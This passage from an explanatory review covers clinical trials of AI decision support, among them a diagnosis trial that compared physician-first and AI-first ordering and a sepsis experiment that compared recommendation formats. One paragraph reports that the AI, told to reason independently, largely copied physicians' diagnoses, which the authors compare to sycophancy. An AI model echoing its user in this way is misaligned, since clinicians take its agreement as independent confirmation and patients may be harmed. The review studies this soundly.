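The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's assessment first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). They took about ten and a half minutes per case, compared with about eleven and a half for those who decided first.

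These results don't support the idea that an early answer makes decisions worse. But the AI was usually right, and physicians who anchor on good advice will do well. The trial included no planted errors, so it can't show what would happen with bad advice. When physicians saw the AI's assessment second, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so the advice sometimes made good answers worse.

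The comparison with conventional resources also has a weakness. The 75% comes from physicians' first answers, before they saw the AI's assessment and could revise. Some might have improved just by looking at the case again, and no group took a second look without AI.

The trial also found a problem with asking the user first. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but it doesn't seem to have done so. In the 29 cases they checked from each group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't.

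Everett and colleagues compare this to sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with their users. It weakens one of the main benefits of a second opinion, because a physician may take the AI's agreement as independent confirmation when the AI's answer is partly copied from the physician's. A designer could avoid this by having the AI complete its analysis before it receives the physician's answer. The trial's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), also reports that in 10% of the cases where physicians answered first, the AI left out the comparison meant to help them reflect.

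### One recommended treatment or several options

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026) provides the strongest evidence against less prescriptive advice. In this experiment, 228 US critical care physicians chose fluids and vasopressors for difficult sepsis cases adapted from real patients. Nearly all had worked in intensive care for at least five years. Each physician decided four to six cases, with 14 to 16 possible treatments per case.

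The AI estimated the risk of each treatment from the death rate among similar past patients who had received it. Physicians saw its advice in one of three formats:

- Recommended Treatment showed the treatment with the lowest estimated risk.
- Options to Consider showed the two or three treatments with the lowest estimated risks.
- Options to Avoid showed one to three treatments with the highest estimated risks.

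Each physician also decided one randomly chosen case without advice. Five intensive-care specialists had rated every treatment without seeing the AI's output, and the researchers counted a choice as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient.

The researchers expected the two sets of options to protect physicians from bad advice by leaving more of the reasoning to them. Bad advice was common in these cases. In the records of 6,928 other patients, the AI's recommendations had looked better on average than what clinicians did, but this advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case.

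| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice | Odds of an optimal choice compared with no advice (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended Treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% | 1.69 (1.10 to 2.58) |
| Options to Consider | 47.9% | 31.2% | 1.08 (0.72 to 1.63) |
| Options to Avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% | 0.81 (0.54 to 1.22) |
| None | 47.1% | – | – |

Physicians given a single recommendation did significantly better than those given options to avoid (p = 0.002), but not significantly better than those given options to consider (p = 0.14). No format differed significantly from working without advice. The interval for the single recommendation lies above 1, but the p value is 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons.

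Physicians with a recommendation did almost 25 percentage points better than if they had always followed it. Much of that gap reflects what they could do anyway, since they would have scored about 47% if they had ignored the AI. The other nine points are surprising because, if they aren't due to chance, the recommendation helped physicians find a better treatment even though the one it recommended was usually not the best.

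### Adapting poor advice

Sivaraman and colleagues explain this with what they call advice adaptation, in which physicians start from a recommendation and change part of it. They arranged the treatments in a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. If the AI recommends stopping both, a physician might stop the fluids but keep one vasopressor, a choice next to the recommendation on the grid.

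With advice, the share of physicians choosing a neighbouring treatment rose from 26% to 39% when the recommendation was poor and fell from 49% to 21% when it was good. Physicians therefore seem to have adjusted poor recommendations more than good ones. These adjustments also helped, since neighbouring treatments were far more likely to be optimal than treatments further away when the advice was poor.

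One patient had sepsis from a kidney infection and very low blood pressure. When physicians saw an AI recommendation, the share who chose to start a vasopressor only if fluids didn't work rose by 24 percentage points. The AI could not have recommended this, because its model didn't include conditional treatments.

Advice adaptation resembles what Rudolph saw in the best trainee anaesthetists, who began with an answer and then tested it. Seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and five of those seven had been shown the single recommendation. One felt as if "someone else was watching over me". But several physicians who were shown options to consider were frustrated when the options contradicted each other, and 23 of those shown options to avoid wanted to know what to do instead.

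Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a single recommendation is easier to take in and leaves physicians more effort to spend on the patient. This is plausible, but a handful of comments can't establish it. They also added the analysis of neighbouring treatments after collecting the data, to explain the main result. With only six cases, the result of that analysis depends heavily on where the best treatments lay on the grid. A physician who moves one step away from the AI's recommendation may well find the right treatment if the AI is wrong by one step, but would still choose a bad one if it is wrong by three.

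Physicians also relied on the recommendation somewhat uncritically. They chose the exact recommended treatment 27% of the time, compared with 8% without advice, and the increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones. Within the same group, some physicians can therefore adapt and improve a bad recommendation while others overrely on it and accept it.

The other formats didn't prevent overreliance either. When the options to consider were poor, the share of physicians who chose one of them rose from 2% to 18%. When the AI wrongly warned against a good treatment, the share who chose that treatment fell from 16% to 4%.

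The experiment's result counts most directly against the idea that removing the single answer is enough to make people reason better. Other kinds of process-oriented support might still help. Options to Consider resembles the shortlist in evaluative AI, but it didn't give physicians the evidence for and against each option, which is the main part of Miller's proposal. Physicians also received a complete description of each patient, so they didn't need help finding information or choosing tests.

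### When the extra work is worthwhile

Miller intends evaluative AI for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to explore, which excludes much expert work. Radiologists in the eye-tracking study took about half a minute to read a mammogram, so a tool that added a minute of reading evidence would roughly triple the time per mammogram. The nine minutes that ExtendAI added might be acceptable when a team plans a patient's cancer treatment, but not when a doctor is treating a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing.

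Support that builds on the user's own ideas can also offer too few new ones. ExtendAI commented on funds that people had already chosen, and one participant wanted "fresher input". An expert who has overlooked a diagnosis may need a tool that names it. Tools that highlight information have a different problem, which is that someone has to decide what to highlight. In the study of pilots, red marks on wet runways discouraged some pilots from choosing airports that they judged to be safe.

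Designers can offer more than one kind of support. In the study of pilots, recommendations seemed to work better for those who had already been using the tool to follow the situation. Sivaraman and colleagues propose starting with the simplest advice and letting physicians open further options. They also suggest that the tool could flag complex cases, where its advice is less reliable, and present its advice differently in those cases. They haven't tested either idea, and physicians who are satisfied with the first answer may never open the other options.
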